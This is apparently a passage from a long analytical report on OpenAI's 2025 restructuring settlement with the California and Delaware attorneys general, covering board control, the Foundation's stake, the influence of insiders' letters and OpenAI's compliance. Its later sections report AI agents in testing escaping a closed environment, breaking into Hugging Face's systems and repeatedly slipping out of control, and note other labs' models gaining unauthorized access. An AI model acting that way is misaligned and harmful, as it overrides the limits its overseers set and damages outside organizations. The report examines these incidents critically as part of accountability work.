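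Obsolete suggests that politics explains some of this. Both attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI's executives had reportedly told The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if the restructuring failed. Altman wrote afterward that he had assured Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. The memorandum's clause on headquarters and its praise for OpenAI's contribution to the state's economy show that jobs were part of the negotiations, but not that Bonta traded away safety or charitable assets to keep them.

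### How much control the Foundation really has

The most common objection is that the two boards overlapped too much. When the deal closed, they shared every director except Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee. If the PBC put profit ahead of the mission, most of the Foundation's directors would have to dismiss themselves from the PBC's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the company. This overlooks the nonprofit board's firing of Altman in November 2023, but the board reversed that decision within days, which supports Weissman's wider point.

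OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success moving together. This makes some sense, since a separate board that met a few times a year might know too little about the company to challenge its managers, and two boards that disagreed could paralyze it. But the charity is in charge because the mission and commercial success will sometimes conflict, and when they do, a shared board is poorly placed to take the charity's side.

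Todor Markov, a former employee who signed the court brief, told Obsolete that the overlap was less serious than it looked, because the attorneys general could still enforce the Foundation directors' duty to the mission. The outcome was better than he had expected. Not For Private Gain gives a less confident assessment, noting that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the power to appoint would chiefly protect them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

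The requirement for independent directors does not solve this, because the PBC's own board decides who counts as independent. Altman does not count because he is an employee. Obsolete identified three more of the eight PBC directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose businesses were OpenAI customers or stood to gain from its growth. Without them, only four of the eight were independent, which is not a majority. The attorneys general seem to have accepted the board's looser standard.

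The special rule for safety and security has a different weakness, which is that neither the memorandum nor the PBC's charter defines "safety and security". The phrase clearly covers testing a model for its ability to write computer viruses. It is less clear whether it covers decisions about lobbying against a safety law, selling models to an army or putting advertisements in a chatbot for teenagers. On any question outside the phrase, the directors may weigh profit again. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying. The memorandum does apply the rule to all the decisions of the Safety and Security Committee, but this is partly circular, since the committee's authority is itself over safety and security.

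An undefined term can also help the public, because a list written in 2025 would probably have missed risks that appeared later, and a regulator can argue for a broad reading. But while the Foundation's view prevails when it disagrees with the PBC about staff and resources, the memorandum has no such rule for disagreements about what counts as a safety question.

Whether the settlement was enough may depend on three documents that OpenAI has not published. They are the written consent of September 15, 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers, the contract that gives the committee its approval right over the PBC, and the agreement under which the PBC supplies staff and technology to the Foundation. California is entitled to a copy of the contract, so Bonta's office can judge whether the approval right is real. The public, and insiders without access to the contract,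 have to take this on trust. Committee members would also struggle to complain publicly of a breach while outsiders don't know what the contract promised them.

Shareholders' power to remove directors is a limited problem. The PBC's charter lets them dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but Not For Private Gain reports that shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At closing, those other shareholders held 74% of the stock, including Microsoft's 27%. If each share carries one vote, they would need about nine-tenths of their shares, including some of Microsoft's, to reach two-thirds of the total. The Foundation would choose the replacements. The power could still make a director hesitate to oppose a profitable release, and it will grow if new share issues dilute the Foundation's stake.

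Dismissing the chief executive may also have become harder. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), the Columbia law professor David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, found that dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do it. The Foundation could get around the rule by first replacing the PBC's directors, but that would be slow in an emergency.

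Finally, the nonprofit lost its special claim to AGI. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which left the nonprofit free to decide that nobody should sell it. That exclusion is gone, and although the Foundation can still block a particular release on safety grounds, it can no longer keep AGI out of commercial use for the sake of fairness to humanity.

### What the Foundation's stake is worth

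OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27%, worth $135 billion, implies the same total.

The Foundation's stake has since become smaller as a share of the company and larger in dollars. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors, which brought its value to $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the company was worth $730 billion before the round, and the Foundation's 26% was worth about $190 billion. After the round the same shares made up 22.3% of the company. The Foundation's control did not shrink, because it comes from the separate Class N stock. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose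 the PBC's directors.

The Foundation also has a warrant that lets it obtain more shares at a set price if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. Starting from $500 billion, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion, and more still if OpenAI issues new shares in the meantime. The further the share price is above the tenfold threshold when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets.

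OpenAI has not published the number of shares or the exact terms, so outsiders cannot value the warrant. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the extra shares might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI's value reached $5 trillion. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description, in which the payment seems to start near zero at about that point and grow from there. Both accounts could be right if the price at which the Foundation can buy is well below the price that triggers the warrant.

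Not For Private Gain treats the warrant's fifteen years as a deadline for reaching the target, and so raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed. If only the price at the end counts, as OpenAI's description suggests, the Foundation gains nothing by reaching the target early. It still gains by making the company as valuable as possible, so the warrant adds to the conflict of interest that the Foundation's ordinary shares already create.

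In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profit above the investors' caps. Valuing that right would require knowing the later caps (which OpenAI has not published), how much money each cap applied to, and how much profit OpenAI will eventually make, which nobody can yet know.

A made-up example shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose that the caps would have let investors, employees and the nonprofit's own small stake, reportedly about 2%, share the first $2 trillion that OpenAI paid out, with everything beyond it going to the nonprofit. Ignoring the warrant, later share issues and the time the nonprofit would have to wait, the two arrangements compare as follows:

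| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the old caps | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | About $3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | About $28.9 trillion | About $8 trillion |

The $30.9 trillion figure is very speculative. Obsolete based it on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the value of AGI. In this example, the old arrangement is worth more to the nonprofit once the total passes about $2.6 trillion. The gap in the last row is so wide that, if OpenAI will end up worth either $500 billion or $30.9 trillion, the old arrangement has the higher average value once the chance of the larger sum exceeds about one in 175.

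A charity need not judge a deal only by its average payoff. It might reasonably prefer a certain $130 billion to a small chance of trillions, and money that arrives before AGI could pay for safety research while it still makes a difference. But OpenAI's purpose concerns what happens if AGI is built. The profit caps were meant for that case, and the Foundation traded away much of its claim on the profits that would follow.

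OpenAI said in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI but did not "in a world of many great AGI companies". If competition keeps OpenAI's profits below the caps, the nonprofit has lost little by their removal, but investors also had little reason to insist on it. Their insistence suggests they saw a real chance of very large profits, although some may simply have wanted shares that were easier to understand and sell.

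The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Obsolete, goes further, calling the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. He thinks control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the company, before counting any profits above the caps. If that figure assumes the nonprofit gave up all control, it is too high, because the Foundation kept the right to appoint the board. But the Foundation gave up the power to run the company directly, and it is unclear what, if anything, it received in return.

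### The coalition's demand for an independent valuation

Civil-society groups had wanted the nonprofit's assets valued before any deal. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked the two offices to reject an earlier plan to give the nonprofit a stake worth $100 billion. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the California coalition's April 2025 petition asked Bonta to calculate the full market value of the assets it wanted moved to independent charities, and estimated that value at up to $300 billion. The settlement does not include a published valuation or a transfer of assets to independent charities.

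The coalition, by then known as EyesOnOpenAI, wrote to Bonta again in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's case. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), it asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and for the nonprofit to receive whatever it was owed before OpenAI sold shares on the stock market. It also asked Bonta to examine whether the Foundation's board was independent enough and was keeping to the memorandum.

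In the letter, the coalition used evidence from the trial to argue that OpenAI's leaders had judged possible structures partly by what they would personally gain, that nobody had fully accounted for the nonprofit's assets, and that text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives raised doubts about who had picked the board. One of the coalition's leaders, Orson Aguilar, said the evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" from Bonta. This was the coalition's most useful accusation because Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed everything material. Proof of an omission would let him reopen the deal without breaking his word.

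The coalition has not publicly shown which fact OpenAI withheld. Some of its complaints are about conduct after October 2025, which could breach the memorandum but could not have misled Bonta when he signed it. For example, the coalition asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract to buy computing equipment from the chipmaker Cerebras, as Russell reported in The Sacramento Bee. The coalition's *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the settlement, puts that contract at $20 billion and dates it to about two months after the memorandum. It also reports that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras.

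Aguilar and Bracy write that "no independent appraiser" confirmed the Foundation had received fair value. OpenAI says independent financial advisers counseled the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously, and Delaware had Moelis analyze the deal. So professionals outside OpenAI's management did examine the price, but the public has not seen their work. An adviser's opinion that a deal is fair usually means the price falls within a reasonable range, and that range could be enormous for an asset as uncertain as the profits above the caps. A published valuation would at least reveal the assumptions, including the caps and how likely the advisers thought OpenAI was to exceed them.

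The coalition had good reason to want this done before a listing. If Bonta found now that the Foundation had received too little, giving it more shares would cost Microsoft, SoftBank, employees and other investors who knew about the dispute or could have asked about it. After a listing, it would also cost pension funds and ordinary savers who had bought at the market price, and a court would be less willing to make them pay. In July 2026 Aguilar and Bracy made this argument to investors. They reported that the coalition had urged the SEC to make sure OpenAI disclosed the risk, and called on the agency to pause the listing or attach conditions until it did. They also wrote that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in reply to a public records request.

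## Whether the insiders' letters changed the outcome

OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control 18 days after the former employees and their allies wrote to Bonta and Jennings. The letter may not have been the reason, since both attorneys general had already been investigating for months, and Musk, California nonprofits, Microsoft and other investors were also pressing OpenAI.

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control, and over the next five months it negotiated the terms of that control with the attorneys general. The insiders' letters may have affected one of these outcomes more than the other.

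### The plan and the result

The table grades the October 2025 result by what the signatories asked for in April.

| Issue | Request in the April letter | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission priority | Profit and all other goals come second to the mission | Directors balance the mission against profit | The mission alone on safety and security; a balance on everything else | Partly won |
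| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit keeps control | The PBC runs the business | The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can halt a release, but does not manage the company | Partly won |
| Attorney general oversight | Attorneys general, directors and people with a special interest can enforce the duty to the mission | Covers only the nonprofit's charitable work | Covers the Foundation's use of its powers and the terms of the settlement; no new rights for anyone else | Partly won |
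| Independent directors | Most of the nonprofit's directors have no direct or indirect interest in the company | No requirement | Most PBC directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies | Partly won |
| Governance of AGI | AGI belongs to the nonprofit or a similar body | AGI belongs to the PBC by default | AGI belongs to the PBC | Lost |
| Duty to stop and assist a competitor | OpenAI keeps this Charter commitment | No mention | The PBC adopts the Charter as its principles | Won |

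Some of these grades are debatable. In its own comparison in November 2025, Not For Private Gain gave the result on independent directors an unqualified "yes", which is more generous than the April wording allows. The Charter commitment counts as a win only under the April wording, because in May the signatories asked for a duty to the Charter in the PBC's certificate of incorporation and did not get one.

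The signatories also failed to preserve the profit caps, and the settlement did not require any director to leave. Whether they got their main request is harder to judge because they worded it in two ways. They asked the attorneys general to "stop the restructuring", but it went ahead. They also asked them not to let it "proceed as planned", and that request was roughly met.

Accounts differ on how much changed. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, described the May plan as "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS. Obsolete concluded in October that the final plan largely gave OpenAI what it had wanted when it first tried to sideline the nonprofit. Both overstate their case. Taylor's description leaves out the loss of direct management and of the mission's general priority over profit. Obsolete's conclusion understates the importance of the Foundation's power to halt a release,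 which the December plan did not include.

The insiders' view changed over the same months. Not For Private Gain (2025), the letter of May 12, called the revised plan "identical in most respects" to the original. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote the letter, discussed the plan in *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin* (2025), a podcast from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, whose summary warned that the promised control could be "a ruse". By November the group considered the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December plan. If that is right, much of the improvement came during private talks after OpenAI's well-publicized reversal.

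### Why OpenAI reversed course in May

OpenAI was still trying to win support for its original plan when the letter went out. On April 17, the date on the letter, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* that the company had named the advisers just when it needed to shore up support for removing the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's lawyers later told Bonta that the nonprofit's board had decided "this month", meaning May, to stay in control. The board therefore decided after the letter had reached the two offices and after it was published on April 23, when Semafor covered it as a 25-page appeal from more than 30 people.

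The same dates fit several other explanations, so timing alone cannot show which pressures mattered. The California coalition petitioned Bonta on April 9, twelve former employees asked to file their court brief on April 11, and Musk's lawsuit was heading for trial. Fortune (2025) listed regulators, AI safety advocates and competitors among the critics whose opposition OpenAI hoped to end by backing down.

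OpenAI's wording suggests that it was responding to people other than the insiders. Its announcement of the reversal credited "civic leaders" and talks with the two attorneys general, and did not mention former employees. Ten days later, its lawyers used the same phrase for the people behind the coalition's petition. In the announcement, Taylor may have meant them or people OpenAI had consulted about its charitable plans, but "civic leaders" would be an odd description of former AI researchers.

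OpenAI's concession was much closer to the former employees' request than to the coalition's, which suggests that the former employees influenced the outcome. OpenAI's silence about them is weak evidence against this, because it had reasons not to thank people who had accused it of betraying its mission.

Jennings may already have been pursuing what the insiders' letter asked for. Her review began six months before the letter, and Bonta's investigation about a year before it. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. It adds that from the start of the review Jennings had focused on keeping the mission first, keeping the nonprofit in control and getting it fair treatment. However, her office published this account after the settlement, when it had reason to present the result as what it had always wanted. A letter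 from her office to OpenAI written before April 2025 would be better evidence.

Musk's attempt to buy OpenAI's assets is another possible cause. DW reports that Taylor testified in May 2026 about the formal offer, which a group led by Musk's company xAI made in February 2025. That same February, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly as a defense against a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain cites that report in its account of the restructuring. So two months before the insiders wrote, OpenAI was already considering a way for the nonprofit to control the PBC without owning most of it.

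But OpenAI had not committed itself to the idea in February. A company can also give a friendly shareholder extra votes to block a takeover without caring whether that shareholder puts a charitable mission first. The takeover bid may explain why OpenAI was considering voting rights, and pressure from the attorneys general may explain why it agreed to use them to protect the mission.

Investors' priorities mainly help explain why OpenAI was able to concede. Investors cared mostly about removing the profit caps, so leaving the nonprofit in control was a much smaller concession for OpenAI than keeping the caps would have been.

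### Where the October terms came from

The settlement also has terms on three of the signatories' smaller requests from April: that the nonprofit's board have enough staff, prompt information from management and outside oversight. But these are fairly standard ways to strengthen a weak board, and the lawyers advising Jennings could easily have thought of them.

The commitment to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it is much less standard. OpenAI's December 2024 announcement did not mention the Charter, which contains that commitment. The signatories asked the attorneys general to preserve it and to find out whether the PBC would adopt the Charter's principles. The settlement requires the PBC to adopt them, and a lawyer in Jennings's office said afterward that the Charter "was important to us". This is one of the closest matches between a request and a result, but the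 Charter had been public since 2018, and anyone investigating OpenAI's mission would have read it.

The rule that PBC directors may consider only the mission on safety and security is perhaps the best evidence that the second letter had an effect. On May 12 the signatories asked for the PBC's certificate of incorporation to include a duty to put the mission first. Three days later OpenAI's lawyers were still telling Bonta that the directors would balance the mission against other interests. By October the certificate contained the mission-only rule, a weaker version of what the signatories had requested because it covered only safety and security.

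A difference in legal citations suggests that the attorneys general did not simply copy the proposal. In a footnote, Not For Private Gain cited section 102(b)(1) of Delaware's corporation law as authority for putting such terms in a certificate, while Delaware's statement of no objection refers to section 141(a). But both sections let a certificate change how directors run a company, so a lawyer who took the idea from the letter might still have chosen to cite section 141(a).

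The attorneys general also had a more recent reason to insist on safety. In their September 2025 letter to OpenAI's board about ChatGPT and suicides, they said OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this, according to Obsolete. That would help explain why the mission-only rule is limited to safety and security, although the signatories wanted the mission to come first in every decision.

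The May letter probably did not prompt OpenAI's promise about the power to dismiss the PBC's directors. OpenAI's lawyers made that promise to Bonta on May 15, three days after the letter and, according to 80,000 Hours, the same day it became public. OpenAI could have seen the letter earlier only if one of its writers or an attorney general's office had shared it, and even then its board would have had at most three days to respond. It is more likely that reporters or the attorneys general had already asked OpenAI about this power.

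The signatories did not mention the Safety and Security Committee in either letter's requests, though its power to halt a release was one of the settlement's most important terms. After the settlement, Page Hedley told Obsolete that this power was one of two "silver linings", along with the mission-only rule. OpenAI had set out the committee's powers in September 2024, and the settlement describes them as "consistent with current practice". The attorneys general seem to have built on an arrangement OpenAI already had.

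The signatories got nothing on AGI and the profit caps, where their requests would have cost investors most, and this is also some evidence of who had influence. Obsolete reports that Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring but agreed to it in return for a stake in the PBC and new partnership terms. Under those terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. Not For Private Gain concedes that nonprofit governance of AGI might have been hard to reconcile with a stock-market listing.

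The insiders had partly anticipated this when they left AGI and the caps out of their May requests. They later made progress on the duty to the mission, which could mean that the attorneys general listened to them or that the insiders had correctly judged what OpenAI would give up.

### What officials, directors and witnesses have said

No official, OpenAI director or trial witness is known to have testified that either letter changed a decision. Neither the Delaware Department of Justice nor the California Attorney General's Office mentioned the letters when it announced the settlement. The Delaware lawyer who explained why the Charter mattered did not credit the insiders in the remarks that Not For Private Gain quotes.

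The Musk trial has not filled this gap so far. *Live updates*, from the San Francisco Bay Area television station KTVU, covers the testimony of Altman and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, on May 12, 2026, but mentions neither letter. The full transcripts and exhibits may contain more. In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy cited oversight by "not 1 but 2 state attorneys general" in the Foundation's favor, so OpenAI had a reason to emphasize the regulators' role over that of its critics.

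OpenAI's lawyers quoted the former employees' court brief to Bonta, but they did not suggest that it had changed anyone's mind.

The letter writers have claimed little credit for the outcome. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded a week after the settlement, Whitmer explained how the attorneys general had rejected the December plan and forced major concessions. In its November statement, Not For Private Gain thanked the April signatories, the California coalition, former OpenAI employees, other advocates and the staff of both offices.

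### How much credit the letters deserve

The attorneys general deserve most of the credit. OpenAI, Delaware and Whitmer, who disagree about much else, all say that the two offices influenced the result, and only those offices could promise OpenAI not to object. The letters probably helped modestly, mainly by giving the officials legal arguments and public support for a position they already leaned toward. An elected attorney general may find it easier to resist a powerful company when Nobel laureates and law professors have publicly said that the law requires it.

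Without the letters, the nonprofit would probably still have kept some form of control. It is less certain that the settlement would have included the Charter or the mission-only rule.

Insiders share even this modest credit with others. Only ten of the April signatories had worked at OpenAI, and the letter relied on public sources. If its legal argument persuaded Bonta or Jennings, the law professors deserve much of the credit. The former employees made the appeal more newsworthy and could say they had worked under the structure they were defending, but nobody has shown that this mattered to either office.

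Four sets of documents could largely settle the question:

- the questions both offices sent OpenAI before and after April 17, 2025, which would show whether they took up any of the thirteen in the letter;
- successive drafts of the settlement, especially the first to include the Charter and the mission-only rule;
- the nonprofit board's minutes from April and May 2025;
- the two offices' emails and meetings with the signatories.

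California's public records law lets the attorney general withhold investigation files, so the public may not see most of these papers soon. The drafts would be the most useful, because if one from before April 17 already contained both clauses, the letters could not have been their source.

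## Whether OpenAI has kept the conditions

The insiders' letters may have helped put the Charter and the mission-only rule into the settlement, but those terms protect the public only if OpenAI follows them. In the first year, OpenAI appears to have met most of the terms that outsiders can check. Many others depend on private contracts and meetings, and OpenAI does not seem to have published the annual report that should have given outsiders more information.

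Both detailed reviews of the record come from critics. Not For Private Gain (2026) published one in September. Three of its five writers had signed the letter of May 12, 2025, but Page Hedley, the only insider behind that letter, did not sign the review. The other, the *OpenAI Report Card*, came out a year after the settlement. EyesOnOpenAI, the California coalition, appears to have published it, because the writers call a May 2026 letter to Bonta their own, and Economic Security Project announced a letter from the coalition to Bonta that month. OpenAI's account is scattered across trial testimony, safety reports and statements to journalists.

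### Twenty terms

Not For Private Gain graded 20 commitments in the settlement as follows.

| Assessment in September 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|
| Compliant | Headquarters in California; control through Class N stock; the same mission for the Foundation and the PBC; publication of the Charter; the committee's power to require safety measures |
| Presumed compliant | Foundation directors' duty to the mission; charitable assets in California; the Foundation's approval of major changes; the committee's approval right over the PBC; the chair's access to PBC board meetings; regular meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; training for directors who sit on both boards |
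| Partly compliant | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | The mission-only rule on safety and security; staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board |
| Uncertain | Governance and conflict-of-interest policies, and PBC committees made up of independent directors |
| Deadline not yet reached | A second director who sits only on the Foundation's board; the annual report on the mission |

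The group presumes compliance where nobody has reported a breach, often because outsiders could not detect one. The timing and content of OpenAI's meetings with the attorneys general are not public. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the committee still has its approval right, because the contract behind it is unpublished. Bonta's office can see the contract and takes part in the meetings, so it should know much more than the critics do.

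OpenAI soon met one of the two remaining deadlines. On September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, to the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. The coalition accuses OpenAI of acting at the last minute, which is unfair, since OpenAI still had about seven weeks. The coalition's stronger criticism is that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Christiano and Zico Kolter, do not also sit on the PBC's board. To have the Foundation overrule the PBC, they would need the votes of at least four directors who help to run the PBC.

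The critics disagree about whether OpenAI changed its mission during the restructuring. The coalition says the company removed explicit references to safety, while Not For Private Gain considers the mission unchanged. For the purposes of the settlement, Not For Private Gain is probably right. The line the insiders quoted from the articles of incorporation in April 2025 did not mention safety, and OpenAI (2026) used the same wording in its policy agenda in June. The coalition also criticizes OpenAI for closing four safety teams, but by the coalition's own account the closures took place over about two years, so some came before the settlement.

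### What the committee has done

Kolter's testimony as chair of the Safety and Security Committee is the best evidence that the settlement works. He told the court in Musk's case on May 12, 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information before a final review had also delayed models many other times. According to Not For Private Gain, he reported no pushback from the company.

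So the committee has used its main power, and the company complied. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work. The public does not know which models it delayed, why, or for how long. The committee already had much of its authority in September 2024, so some of the delays may have come before the settlement. A lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked them for a major sacrifice.

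A harder test came two months later, on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face had detected the attack.

The settlement makes the committee responsible for overseeing safety and security during "model development", as well as letting it delay a release. The power to delay a release is little help if a model does harm during testing. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that it "was not required" to stop them. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Either its access to information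 was inadequate, or it made a serious mistake by knowingly letting the tests continue.

The incident is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the mission-only rule, which binds the PBC's directors. The decisions in June and July may never have reached them, and a careless decision is not necessarily made for profit. To prove a breach, a regulator would probably need board minutes or messages showing that the directors weighed the cost of a delay. Not For Private Gain's grade of "potentially noncompliant" therefore seems about right.

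OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. The company also paused some training and testing in August while it improved security. On November 16 it announced that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangement includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessments could give the public better information than the settlement does, but the settlement does not require them, so OpenAI could end them without breaching it.

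OpenAI's rules were also out of date. Its Preparedness Framework sets out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model needs at each level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain objects that the framework did not yet specify safeguards for that level, so OpenAI had to improvise them. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025, and the framework did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework. An outdated policy gives the committee less to hold the PBC to, though it does not breach the settlement.

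California's AI safety law, SB 53, gives some of OpenAI's safety promises more force, because a developer that breaks its own published framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain considers it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such a model was involved in the Hugging Face incident.

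Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of a model. In February, OpenAI disputed a similar accusation from a watchdog about an earlier model.

### Staff and directors' interests

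The committee consists of part-time directors, so it needs staff to check the work of a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has any. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and its known hires work on grants and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive.

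If the committee lacks staff, the Foundation may be more at fault than the PBC. The Foundation's board decides what help the Foundation reasonably needs, so the PBC would breach its duty to supply staff only if it refused a request. Nobody has reported a refusal. PBC employees may also be helping the committee without a public announcement, although people who report to the PBC's managers are poorly placed to investigate those managers.

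Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this leaves out the Foundation's duty to oversee the PBC. Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation had safety researchers, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as a full description of its role. But his answer is consistent with the Foundation's hiring so far.

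The directors' outside interests have become more of a problem since the settlement. In July 2026, OpenAI added two people to both boards: David Vélez, who leads the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who leads the bank BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counts six of the PBC's nine directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, up from four of eight in October 2025. OpenAI can still call most of its directors independent, because the PBC's board decides which ties matter.

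Some of these ties matter more than others. A bank that buys OpenAI's software does not necessarily gain when OpenAI takes risks to increase its profits, and might prefer a cautious supplier. Altman's interests are more direct. The coalition reports that he holds a stake of about $1.7 billion in the energy company Helion, which has discussed selling power to OpenAI, and more than $2 billion in total across roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The settlement requires OpenAI to have a conflict-of-interest policy, but OpenAI has not disclosed the policy's details, so outsiders cannot tell whether Altman has to stay out of these deals.

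The Foundation's grants fit its mission, according to Not For Private Gain, but it is spending slowly. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, or about 0.5% of a stake worth roughly $190 billion. US law would require a private foundation to spend about 5%. The settlement sets no minimum, and the Foundation may struggle to sell many shares before OpenAI goes public. Still, Altman said in an August interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, money the Foundation spends years from now will come too late to influence how AGI first arrives.

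### The missing annual report

If the year is counted from the restructuring, the PBC's first annual report on the mission was due by October 28, 2026. OpenAI had not published one by early September, and none seems to have appeared since. OpenAI might argue that "annually" refers to a calendar or financial year, so the report is not late yet. But this is one of the few terms that anyone can check without access to OpenAI's records, so a long delay would be a reason to doubt that OpenAI is keeping the others.

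Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for the report. It asks OpenAI to explain which decisions count as "safety and security", what the committee knew before the Hugging Face incident, and whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon. It also asks how OpenAI would carry out its promise to stop competing with a safer project, since OpenAI has said little publicly about what would make it act.

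The settlement does not require the report to include answers to any of these questions. A promotional report about medical research and free ChatGPT accounts could arguably meet the requirement. The attorneys general can ask for more information at their regular meetings, but they do not have to publish the answers.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and, several weeks later, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

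California Attorney General Bonta mainly accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public by claiming to have those safeguards. In the complaint, he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents.

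Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Bonta is also seeking civil penalties. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that Bonta appeared to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office.

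Pusateri has a point, because Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's incident was the most serious. Similar failures elsewhere do not refute the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. According to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the case was at an early stage in late November, when Bonta defended it in his newsletter, writing that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety".

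The complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance is conduct that endangers a whole community, such as polluting a river, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end the danger. The opening paragraphs do not mention the settlement, the committee or OpenAI's charitable purpose.

Bonta has not explained this choice, but there are practical reasons for it. To win under charity law or the mission-only rule, he would probably have to show what the directors knew and considered, and for that he would need the internal records he says OpenAI has withheld. He can make a case about unsafe testing and misleading statements largely from what OpenAI did and told the public. Unfair competition law also provides for penalties, which the memorandum does not. By suing over the memorandum, he would in effect have admitted that the deal he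 negotiated had failed within about a year.

The choice does not mean that Bonta thinks OpenAI has kept the conditions. He reserved all his rights when he signed the memorandum, and his office confirmed an investigation of OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident became public. He could still bring a charity claim. But the most serious action either attorney general is known to have taken since the settlement does not rely on its terms.

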